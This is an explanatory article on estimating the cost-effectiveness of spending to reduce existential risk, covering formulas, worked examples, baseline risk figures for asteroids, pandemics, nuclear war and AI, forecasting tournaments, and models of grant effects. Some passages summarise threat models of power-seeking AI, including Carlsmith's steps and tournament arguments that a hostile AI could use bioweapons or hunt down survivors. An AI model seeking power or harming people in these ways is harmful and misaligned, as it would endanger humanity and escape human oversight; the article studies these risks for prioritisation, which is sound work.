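# Estimating the cost-effectiveness of spending to reduce existential risk

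## What an estimate of existential-risk spending consists of

Cost-effectiveness estimates compare the good a program does with the money it takes. Health economists have long made them for vaccines and mosquito nets. Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers, economists and grantmakers has also made them for efforts to reduce the chance that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future. Donors use the results to choose between causes, such as malaria and engineered pandemics, and between projects within one cause. Governments could use them to decide how much to spend on protection. The published figures range over many orders of magnitude, mostly because estimators multiply together a few inputs that they can seldom check.

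### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), gives the field's standard definition of an existential risk. It is a risk that could either cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in a good direction. Besides extinction, the definition covers a civilization that stagnates forever, one that reaches technological maturity in a flawed form that can't be fixed, and one that starts well and then ruins its prospects.

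Defining humanity's "potential" requires a view on what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the usual definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. The objection has less force against estimates that cover only extinction. All the early estimates do this, if only because deaths are easier to count than the harm from a permanent tyranny.

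A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who can rebuild. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) loosely sets the threshold at 100 million deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years or so and people can live in that time only if the last 1% survive.

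Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, writes the same thought as a welfare formula in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

$$W = \mathbb{E}\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, $u$ is the wellbeing it yields, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $S_t$ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression lowers $c_t$ for some years, whereas extinction sets $S_t$ to 0 from then on, so every later term is 0.

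The contrast is this sharp only if humanity recovers from lesser catastrophes. If a plague killed half of humanity and the population never fully recovered, part of the loss would be permanent too. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, identify recovery as an important assumption behind the case for putting extinction first, and argue that standard population models do not support that case.

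### Why nobody can measure success directly

Researchers can't measure the effect of extinction prevention the way they measure the effect of bed nets, by distributing them in some villages but not others and then comparing deaths. There is only one humanity, so there is no control group. Researchers can also only ever observe survival, because no one would be left to observe an extinction.

Past outcomes help little in estimating the existential risk from new technologies. Bostrom argues that humanity's survival through hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids and volcanoes is good evidence that the risk from natural hazards is small over a century, but we have no such record with advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no direct precedent for extinction by bioweapon, so they estimated its probability from an informal survey of conference participants,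 an earlier assessment of laboratory accidents, and an extrapolation from the death tolls of past attacks and wars.

Humanity's survival over the next century would be almost no evidence that a program had reduced existential risk. Suppose the risk for the century is 10%, and a program either cuts it to 9.99% or does nothing. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 90.01% if the program works and 90% if it doesn't, so survival would be almost equally likely either way. SoGive, a group that advises donors, concedes that there may never be enough evidence to say whether a project has reduced the total risk over humanity's future by a given amount.

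Asteroids are the closest to an exception. Astronomers know roughly how often large ones have struck and can count how many they have found. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, reports that surveys have tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across. But nobody has ever averted an impact, so the chance that a warning would help is still a guess, and Newberry used 1 in 20 as a placeholder.

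### The basic formula

Since they cannot observe outcomes, estimators build the answer from parts:

**good per dollar = baseline risk × relative risk reduction × value of what is saved ÷ cost**

*Baseline risk* is the probability of the catastrophe, over a stated period, if nobody makes the grant. *Relative risk reduction* is the fraction of that probability the grant removes. The *value of what is saved* may be the number of people now alive, their remaining years of life, or all the lives that would have followed. *Cost* can be hard to assign because a program often has several benefits. Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced a century of better health systems worldwide at $250 billion, and assumed that the same systems would cut deaths from ordinary bioterrorism and biowarfare by a fifth. Counting the full $250 billion as the cost of preventing extinction therefore overstates that cost.

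Newberry inverts the formula to get dollars per life saved: cost ÷ (probability of impact × lives lost × chance that a warning averts the loss). The asteroid surveys had cost about $600 million. For asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometers across, Newberry assumes a 1-in-5,000 chance of impact in a century and 1.9 billion deaths. With the 1-in-20 placeholder for the chance that a warning averts the loss, this gives about $31,600 per life saved. For asteroids above 10 kilometers, the chance of impact drops to 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumes that such an impact has a 1% chance of ending the species and that a humanity confined to Earth would otherwise have about 10<sup>14</sup> lives ahead of it, which gives $18,000 per life saved. If Newberry instead assumes the larger future population of a humanity that spreads through the Solar System, and changes nothing else, each dollar saves around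 500 million future lives.

The relative reduction is easy to confuse with the *absolute* reduction, which is the baseline risk times the relative reduction, measured in percentage points. A 1% relative reduction removes 0.1 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 0.001 from a 0.1% risk, so saying that a program reduces the risk by 1% means very little without the baseline. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1% relative reduction and changed only the baseline. With the conference survey's 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, saving a year of life costs about 12 cents. With the lowest figure from their laboratory-accident model, it costs $1,600, more than 12,000 times as much.

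Some estimators guess the absolute reduction in risk directly, without first estimating the baseline risk. This is legitimate, but the reduction still can't exceed the baseline. If the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is one in a million per century, no budget can reduce it by a hundredth of a percentage point (one in 10,000).

### A worked example

Small absolute reductions in risk are usually measured in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. Suppose a $100 million grant reduces extinction risk by one basis point. If the risk was 10%, it is now 9.99%, a relative reduction of one part in a thousand. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the grant saves 8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $100 million ÷ 820,000, or about $122 each. Newberry estimated that the most effective traditional charities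 save a life for around $3,500.

"In expectation" refers to expected value, which is the average of an action's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the grant makes no difference, because humanity would have survived anyway or dies out regardless. In the remaining case, it saves all 8.2 billion people. That averages to 820,000 people per case, though there is no case in which the grant saves 820,000 people. Even in the case where the grant prevents extinction, people would see only an uneventful century and couldn't tell that the grant was the reason.

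Official bodies use the same kind of average. *Asteroid detection*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites a 2010 National Research Council estimate that asteroid strikes cause an average of 91 deaths a year. Most years have no such deaths, and the average reflects very rare years with enormous tolls. Boslough (2019) calls expected fatalities per year a flawed and confusing proxy for the danger, but still uses it because it is relatively easy to estimate and applies everywhere.

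Bostrom uses these probabilities to mean the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available, not an observed frequency. Removing a basis point of risk therefore means reducing that observer's confidence that an existential catastrophe will occur by one basis point.

The $122 figure assumes that $100 million reduces risk by one basis point. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck 2024) cites a finding by Laura Duffy of the research group Rethink Priorities that, in surveys, researchers in the field typically credit an effective project with a reduction of 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. The worked example uses the favorable end of that range. At the other end, a basis point costs $10 billion and saving a life costs about $12,200, which is more than it costs with bed nets.

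### Units and how to convert them

Writers state the same quantity in several ways. The most common is dollars per basis point, which AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* calls cost per 0.01% of extinction probability. Basis points per billion dollars is the same ratio inverted, so higher is better. "Dollars per world saved" multiplies the price of a basis point by 10,000. The result is useful for comparison, but nobody could eliminate the whole probability at that constant price, because the cheap opportunities run out first.

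Health economists measure health losses in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. Converting lives lost into DALYs requires an estimate of how many years each person would lose. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* subtracts a worldwide mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 years, a figure the paper itself calls very naive. The estimate treats all those years as healthy, and it applies better to a catastrophe tomorrow than to one in 2090.

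| Unit | Favorable end | Unfavorable end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars per basis point | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Basis points per $1 billion | 10 | 0.1 |
| Dollars per world saved | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Dollars per present life saved | $122 | $12,200 |
| Dollars per DALY averted | $3.75 | $375 |

The choice of unit can change how cost-effective a program looks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 12 cents per life-year counts about 10<sup>16</sup> future life-years. It assumes that $250 billion would remove 1% of a 2% risk, which is two basis points at $125 billion each. Counting only people now alive, the same spending comes to about $152,000 per life. The program is a bargain only if the distant future counts, which the 12-cent figure alone does not show.

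An estimate in basis points also needs to specify the period over which the risk is measured. SoGive separates the risk in one century from the cumulative risk over humanity's whole future, and the two can differ greatly. For a future of at most 800,000 years with the same risk in every century, SoGive calculates that raising the chance of lasting that long by one basis point would require cutting the risk per century from one in six to about 11 in 10,000, a reduction of 1,656 basis points, and keeping it there. When a source gives a cost per basis point without a period, it most likely means risk over the present century.

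### From "Astronomical Waste" to simulation models

The value term came first. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if future lives count as much as present ones, every delay in settling space means that an immense number of lives are never lived. He concluded that humanity should still put safety ahead of speed, because the resources of the universe will last for billions of years. A delay uses up only a small fraction of that time, while extinction forfeits all of it. On this reasoning, a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

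His 2013 paper restates the point in lives. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, there will be at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (a ten-thousandth of a basis point) would then save at least 100 million lives in expectation. Neither paper estimates what such a reduction would cost.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $20 billion asteroid-defense system that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over the century. He assumed, based on the lifespan of an earlier human species, that a population of 10 billion would otherwise survive for 1.6 million years, which makes 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> life-years. The system would save half of one millionth of that, or an expected 8 billion life-years, at $2.50 each. (Millett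 and Snyder-Beattie cite the result with a cost of $1 billion, but only $20 billion yields $2.50.) In the other units, the system removes 0.005 basis points of risk, at $4 trillion per basis point, and costs nearly $5 million for each person now alive whom it saves in expectation.

For more than a decade the method stayed close to Matheny's. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied it to biosecurity in 2017 and reused his figure of 1.6 million years. Newberry redid the asteroid estimate in 2021, using newer impact probabilities and the actual cost of past surveys instead of the cost of a hypothetical system. Both multiplied a few point estimates, or at most calculated a high and a low case.

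In 2023, Rethink Priorities changed the calculation by splitting the effect of a grant into the chance that it has any effect, the chance that it lowers the risk rather than backfiring and raising it, and the size of the effect in either case. It also let the level of risk and the value of each period vary over the future, whereas Matheny had fixed one population and one span of years. Its public tool draws the uncertain inputs at random from ranges, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the spread of results along with the average. Users can see from the spread that a project with a high average has no effect in most of the runs.

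## How likely the catastrophes are without new spending

The baseline risk is the first input in the formula and multiplies all the others, so an analyst who sets it ten times too high overestimates a grant's cost-effectiveness tenfold. Published baselines for a single hazard can differ by much more. Those for extinction through nuclear war differ by a factor of several million.

### Where the probabilities come from

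For natural hazards, researchers start from historical frequencies. With asteroids and comets, the chance that an impact would kill everyone is harder to estimate than how often impacts happen. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that works on food supply after disasters, cites a 2022 paper by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts the extinction risk from asteroids and comets at 2.2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> over a century. Salotti counts only comets more than 100 kilometers across, because he thinks people could survive somewhere on Earth after a smaller impact. One of Grilo's reviewers guessed that comets over 10 kilometers are 500 times as likely to hit and would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, which would make the risk 100 times Salotti's estimate.

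Wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics also have a historical record, but no recorded event comes close to eight billion deaths. Researchers fit a curve to the death tolls of smaller events and extend it, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did for bioweapons. The resulting probability depends on how fast the curve falls beyond the largest recorded event, and data on small events provide very little information about that.

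Advanced AI has no such record, so some analysts look for events that resemble its arrival. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. It compares AGI to the arrival of a much more intelligent species, which wipes out an average of 6.7% of existing species on his weighting. Past inventions that looked threatening give about 3.9%, but none of them ended humanity, so that figure depends heavily on his starting statistical assumption. Other alleged extinction threats, such as supernovae and bioterrorism, give 0.005%. The estimated chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the comparisons.

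Another method is to ask experts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question gave no end date. Using the mean instead of the median makes the baseline risk about three times as high.

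Forecasters can also break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, did this for AI systems that seek power. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four steps:

- Highly capable systems that plan strategically become feasible to build by 2070 (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
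- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

The product is about 14%. An existential catastrophe requires further steps, which lower Carlsmith's estimate to 5%. Breaking the estimate into steps shows where people disagree, but doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an essay for a contest on AI risk, notes that Carlsmith's reviewers used the same framework and reached estimates about six orders of magnitude apart.

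### Figures for each hazard

The best-known figures are in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced separate medians for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and for experts on each hazard. Most of the numbers in the table come from Hadshar, but the experts' nuclear figure comes from Grilo and their total comes from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

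The last column comes from a newer expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel estimated the risk of a global catastrophe, not extinction, assuming that AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030.

| | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Domain experts, 2022 | Newer expert panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2021–2120 | to 2100 | to 2100 | to 2100 |
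| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Over 10% of people die within five years |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – | – |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – | – |
| Total | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 15% |

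Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than the tournament's definition, and his period is 20 years longer. These differences probably explain some of the gap between his estimates and the superforecasters', but the gap varies greatly by risk. The two estimates for nuclear war are nearly the same, while Ord's is 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pandemics.

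The superforecasters' pandemic figures are also weaker evidence than the rest. The institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so it left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them only once, in a later survey. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a 2% baseline to estimate that biosecurity costs 12 cents per life-year. If an analyst uses the survey's 0.01% anyway, the same program costs about $25 per life-year.

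### Why the tournament's two groups did not converge

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. They made individual forecasts, then refined them in teams over four stages. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and the organizers gave prizes for good reasoning.

The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. The scores therefore measure how well participants knew other people's opinions, and it's unclear how well that predicts accuracy about the distant future.

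Forecasters with higher scores gave lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. The scores don't necessarily show that the lower figures are better, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

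The organizers hoped that argument would bring the groups' views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

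That may explain why nobody changed their mind, but it doesn't show which side was wrong. The participants also disagreed on substance. Skeptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. The worried side listed many possible means, including bioweapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

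Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive accounts for only part of the gap. Among the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When asked in the survey to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a median forecast of 1%. The same assumption raised the experts' median from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it.

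### Nuclear war and Grilo's estimate

Grilo puts the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per year, about six in a trillion, for a typical year from 2025 to 2050. He gets there by combining two estimates. The first extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and gives 6.36 × 10<sup>−14</sup> per year for extinction by any war. The second multiplies three factors:

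1. *A nuclear weapon goes off in war (1.31% per year).* In January 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 29% chance of this before 2050, which Grilo spreads evenly over the years. History gives almost the same rate, with nuclear attacks in one year out of 79.
2. *The world then can't produce enough food (4.22%).* Grilo simulates the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities, and the soot that the fires send into the stratosphere. He counts food as insufficient above about 84 million tonnes of soot, when a model of harvests gives less than 1,910 calories per person per day even if people share food equally, waste none at home and eat the crops now fed to livestock. His two estimates of soot per kiloton differ by a factor of 68.
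3. *The shortage ends in extinction (one in a million).* Mammal species typically last about a million years, so Grilo uses one in a million.

The product is 5.53 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Grilo then takes the geometric mean of the two estimates:

$$\sqrt{(6.36\times10^{-14})\times(5.53\times10^{-10})}\approx 5.93\times10^{-12}$$

The third factor is the weakest, because a species that lasts a million years has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year, and there's no clear reason why the chance should be the same in a global famine. Grilo compares his figure with a guess by Luke Oman, a co-author of research on nuclear winter, who put the chance of extinction at 0.001% to 0.01% if 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure, though for almost twice as much soot.

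The third factor could account for nearly all of the disagreement with the tournament. The superforecasters' median implies an annual risk of 3.57 × 10<sup>−6</sup> up to 2050, about 600,000 times Grilo's estimate. The nuclear experts' median implies a risk about 7 million times his. If both groups accepted his first two factors and thought extinction could come only through famine, the superforecasters would have to put the third at about 0.65% and the experts at about 8%.

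The choice of the geometric mean also affects the result. Someone who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean instead, which is about 2.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or 47 times Grilo's result.

A more general reason for a higher figure is that the whole method might be wrong. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that it is, and that the true annual risk is then one in 100,000, as Ord's figure implies. This possibility alone adds 10<sup>−11</sup> per year, more than Grilo's entire estimate. Grilo agrees that such a low estimate deserves suspicion, but argues that the record of past wars makes extinction by war astronomically unlikely, and that unknown factors could as easily lower the risk as raise it. His estimate is this low only because he is very confident in extrapolating from past wars.

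The calculation also leaves out some routes to disaster. One of Grilo's reviewers listed the loss of governments, power grids and fuel supplies, which might cause a collapse that ends in extinction much later. A war could also change the values of the civilization that recovers, which would matter for existential risk even if nobody expected extinction. Grilo replies that the largest possible first strike could destroy an area equal to only 3.4% of the world's urban land, and that humanity would very probably recover from a collapse.

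Many tournament participants shared some of his skepticism. They thought it far-fetched that a war would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, since it would probably spare some islands and parts of the Southern Hemisphere. Grilo suspects that people are reluctant to give probabilities below 1% for events they don't understand, even when the true probability could be many orders of magnitude lower. He may be right, but that wouldn't support his particular estimate.

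### From catastrophe to extinction

The same step, from a disaster that kills many people to one that leaves nobody, matters for every hazard. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction medians by their catastrophe medians gives a rough idea of how likely they thought it was. (This is only approximate, since the ratio of two medians needn't be the median of the ratios.)

| Hazard, to 2100 | Over 10% die within five years | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
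| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pandemics | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

AI has the highest ratio, presumably because a hostile AI, unlike a famine or a plague, could go on looking for survivors. The ratio is 25% for the tournament's AI experts. The 2023 contest essay uses a still higher figure from Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. The essay multiplies this by a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which it derives from two other Metaculus questions, to get a 12% chance of an *existential* catastrophe. But if 95% of humanity died, about 400 million people would still be alive, so the calculation assumes that they could never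 rebuild.

In models that start with a total risk and divide it among hazards, these ratios determine much of the comparison between causes before the modeler estimates what any grant does. Suppose a $10 million grant would reduce the risk from AI by the same fraction as an equal grant would reduce the risk from nuclear war. The relative value of the two grants then depends only on the sizes of the two risks. The AI grant is 100 times as good as the nuclear grant with Ord's figures, five times as good with the superforecasters' extinction figures, and about half as good with their catastrophe figures.

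The superforecasters' median extinction probabilities for the separate hazards sum to about 0.47%, but their median for the total, which the organizers asked for separately, is 1%. A modeler who uses the 1% has to decide how to allocate the remaining 0.53 percentage points or so.

The superforecasters gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they may have seen AI as underfunded.

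### Whether newer forecasts have moved

Ord's figures, the tournament, the 2023 survey of researchers and Grilo's estimate all predate the AI advances and incidents of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's 38 shorter-range questions with known answers. AI progressed faster than either the superforecasters or the experts expected. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

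This counts against the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, to the extent that they chose such a low number because they expected slow progress. Their estimate of 1% if AGI arrives by 2070 is a better baseline for someone who now expects AGI by then. But this evidence does not show that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

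It's harder to tell whether experts have become more worried. The newer panel gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave, even though the panel was assuming rapid progress. Under that assumption, the median panelist attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, while the tournament experts' medians imply 60%. These are different people answering somewhat different questions, so I don't think the comparison is evidence for or against a rise.

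Other polls from 2026 don't settle the matter. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, but these people had chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models, but these learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent of human opinion. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, September 2026) reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. That result can't serve as a baseline, because two people can both find a risk intolerable when one puts it at 1% and the other at 50%.

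## How models estimate what a grant does to the risk

Once estimators have a baseline risk, they need the share of it that the grant removes. They usually have even less evidence for this share than for the baseline. Nobody has observed a grant preventing an extinction, so estimators assume the share outright, build it up from smaller steps, compare the grant with other grants, or ask people who know the field.

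### The main methods

The simplest method is to assume that a given budget removes some fraction of the risk, as Matheny did when he supposed that $20 billion of asteroid defenses would halve the chance of extinction by impact. That fraction has a physical meaning for asteroids, because a system that finds and deflects half of the dangerous objects roughly halves the danger, but it has no comparable meaning for a grant that trains researchers or strengthens a treaty.

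Another method is to estimate each step between the grant and the reduction in risk, then multiply the estimates. Suppose a hypothetical fellowship trains 10 biosecurity researchers for $1 million. 30% of them would not have entered the field otherwise, each has a 1% chance of producing an important safeguard, governments adopt such a safeguard 10% of the time, and an adopted safeguard removes 1% of the risk. The expected relative reduction is 10 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.003%. With a baseline risk of 3%, the absolute reduction is 0.009 basis points for $1 million, or 9 basis points per $1 billion. If each of the last three guesses is double the true value, the result is eight times too high.

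Funders can check the early links in the chain by counting the trainees and by comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, since the two groups should be about equally able. If far more of the first group end up working in biosecurity, the fellowship probably caused the difference. A single year's intake is too small for this comparison, so a funder would have to pool several years. This kind of comparison can't test the last link, from a safeguard to the chance of extinction.

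Chains can also lead to double counting. If a safeguard needs both a scientist and a lobbyist, and the funder of each claims the whole reduction in risk, the claims add up to twice the real effect. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. In this case it gives each funder half. Calculating it for many parties requires knowing what would have happened without each combination of them, so in practice an estimator can only reduce the credit when a result needed many other people.

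A funder who doesn't trust such chains can compare grants with one another. A rubric that awards points for things like the strength of the team and how neglected the problem is would be quick to use, but a grant with eight points may be fifty times as good as one with four, or barely better. Asking people for ratios is more informative. If someone says that grant A is worth five of grant B, and B is worth ten of grant C, then A should be worth fifty of C, and the funder can check this by asking about A and C directly. Ratios alone can't be converted into basis points of risk reduction. Someone must estimate the effect of at least one grant by another method, and any error in that estimate carries over to all the others.

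The remaining method is to ask experts to estimate the effect directly. The surveys that Clatterbuck cites used this method and produced a range of 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. The experts have never been able to compare such estimates with outcomes, and they may overestimate the effect because they are judging the value of work in their own field.

### A fixed fraction of the biological risk

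Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the first method. The World Bank had estimated that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated their figure of $250 billion for a century of better health systems from this estimate. They assumed the spending would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because whoever made a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably have designed it to overcome medical countermeasures.

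They inverted the basic formula to get a cost per life-year:

$$\text{cost per life-year}=\frac{C}{N\times L\times R}$$

These are the inputs for extinction:

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost, $C$ | $250 billion | Extrapolated from the World Bank's five-year estimate |
| Relative reduction, $R$ | 1% | Assumed |
| Life-years lost, $L$ | 10<sup>16</sup> | Matheny's assumptions about population and survival, rounded down from 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
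| Extinctions per century, $N$, first model | 0.0005 to 0.02 | Two medians from a conference survey |
| Second model | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | Derived from laboratory-accident rates and an assumed chance that a pandemic ends humanity |
| Third model | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | Derived from past death tolls and an assumed chance that 5 billion deaths lead to extinction |

With the survey's 2%, the expected saving is 0.02 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01 = 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> life-years. Dividing $250 billion by this gives $0.125 per life-year. With 0.05%, the saving is 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> life-years, at $5 each. Using the full 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> life-years would reduce these costs to about $0.08 and $3.

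The low end of this range, $0.125, uses the 2% chance of extinction that the conference participants gave for an *engineered* pandemic. The high end, $5, uses the 0.05% chance they gave for a *natural* one. So $0.125 is the survey's only estimate of the cost of protection against bioweapons, and $5 is not a pessimistic estimate of the same cost.

The second model's inputs are mostly about accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the world's such research, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a number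 they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting cost is between $31 and $1,600 per life-year. If they had assumed one in 1,000, the cost would be a tenth as much, and the accident data can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

The third model extends a *power law*, a curve on which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons, the factor is about three. Extending the curve to 5 billion deaths gives a probability of 0.000014 per attack. With one attack a year, and an assumed 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction, the annual risk is 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. For wars, the same reasoning gives an annual risk of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, with one new war every two years and bioweapons causing the deaths in a tenth of the worst wars.

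These two risks correspond to $18 and $50 per life-year, which the paper presents as the ends of a range. But terrorism and war are separate ways extinction could happen, so it would make more sense to add the risks. The total is about 0.019% per century, which lowers the cost to $13 per life-year.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also compare these figures with the cost of preventing ordinary biological disasters, assuming one a century with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. For these disasters, the same $250 billion works out at $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, so preventing extinction looks over 150 times cheaper even at $1,600. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that changing the $250 billion would not affect this comparison, since the same cost appears on both sides. But the comparison assumes that better health systems remove 1% of the extinction risk. If they remove 0.01%, the $1,600 becomes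 $160,000, and most of the advantage over the $250,000 figure disappears.

An estimator who can't defend a particular value of $R$ can solve for the value a program would need. For example, the three-person office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention costs less than $1 million a year, or at most $100 million over a century. That is 1/2,500 of the cost of the health systems. To be as cost-effective as they are, the office would have to remove only 1/2,500 of 1% of the risk, or four parts in a million. A reader may find it easier to judge whether the office removes at least that much risk than to estimate how much it removes.

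### Allowing for failure and backfire

With a single assumed fraction, one can't tell whether a program reliably does a little good or has a small chance of doing a lot. It also leaves out the possibility of harm. A more detailed calculation separates these outcomes:

$$\text{expected reduction}=p\,[\,q\,g-(1-q)\,b\,]$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the project affects the risk, $q$ is the chance that an effect is good, $g$ is the reduction in risk if it is good, and $b$ is the increase if it is bad.

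In one scenario that Clatterbuck describes, Laura Duffy gave a project a 20% chance of having any effect and a 55% chance that an effect would be good. She also assumed that a backfire would be smaller than a success. If a success removes 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion and a backfire adds half as much, the expected reduction is 0.2 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 5) = 0.65 basis points per $1 billion.

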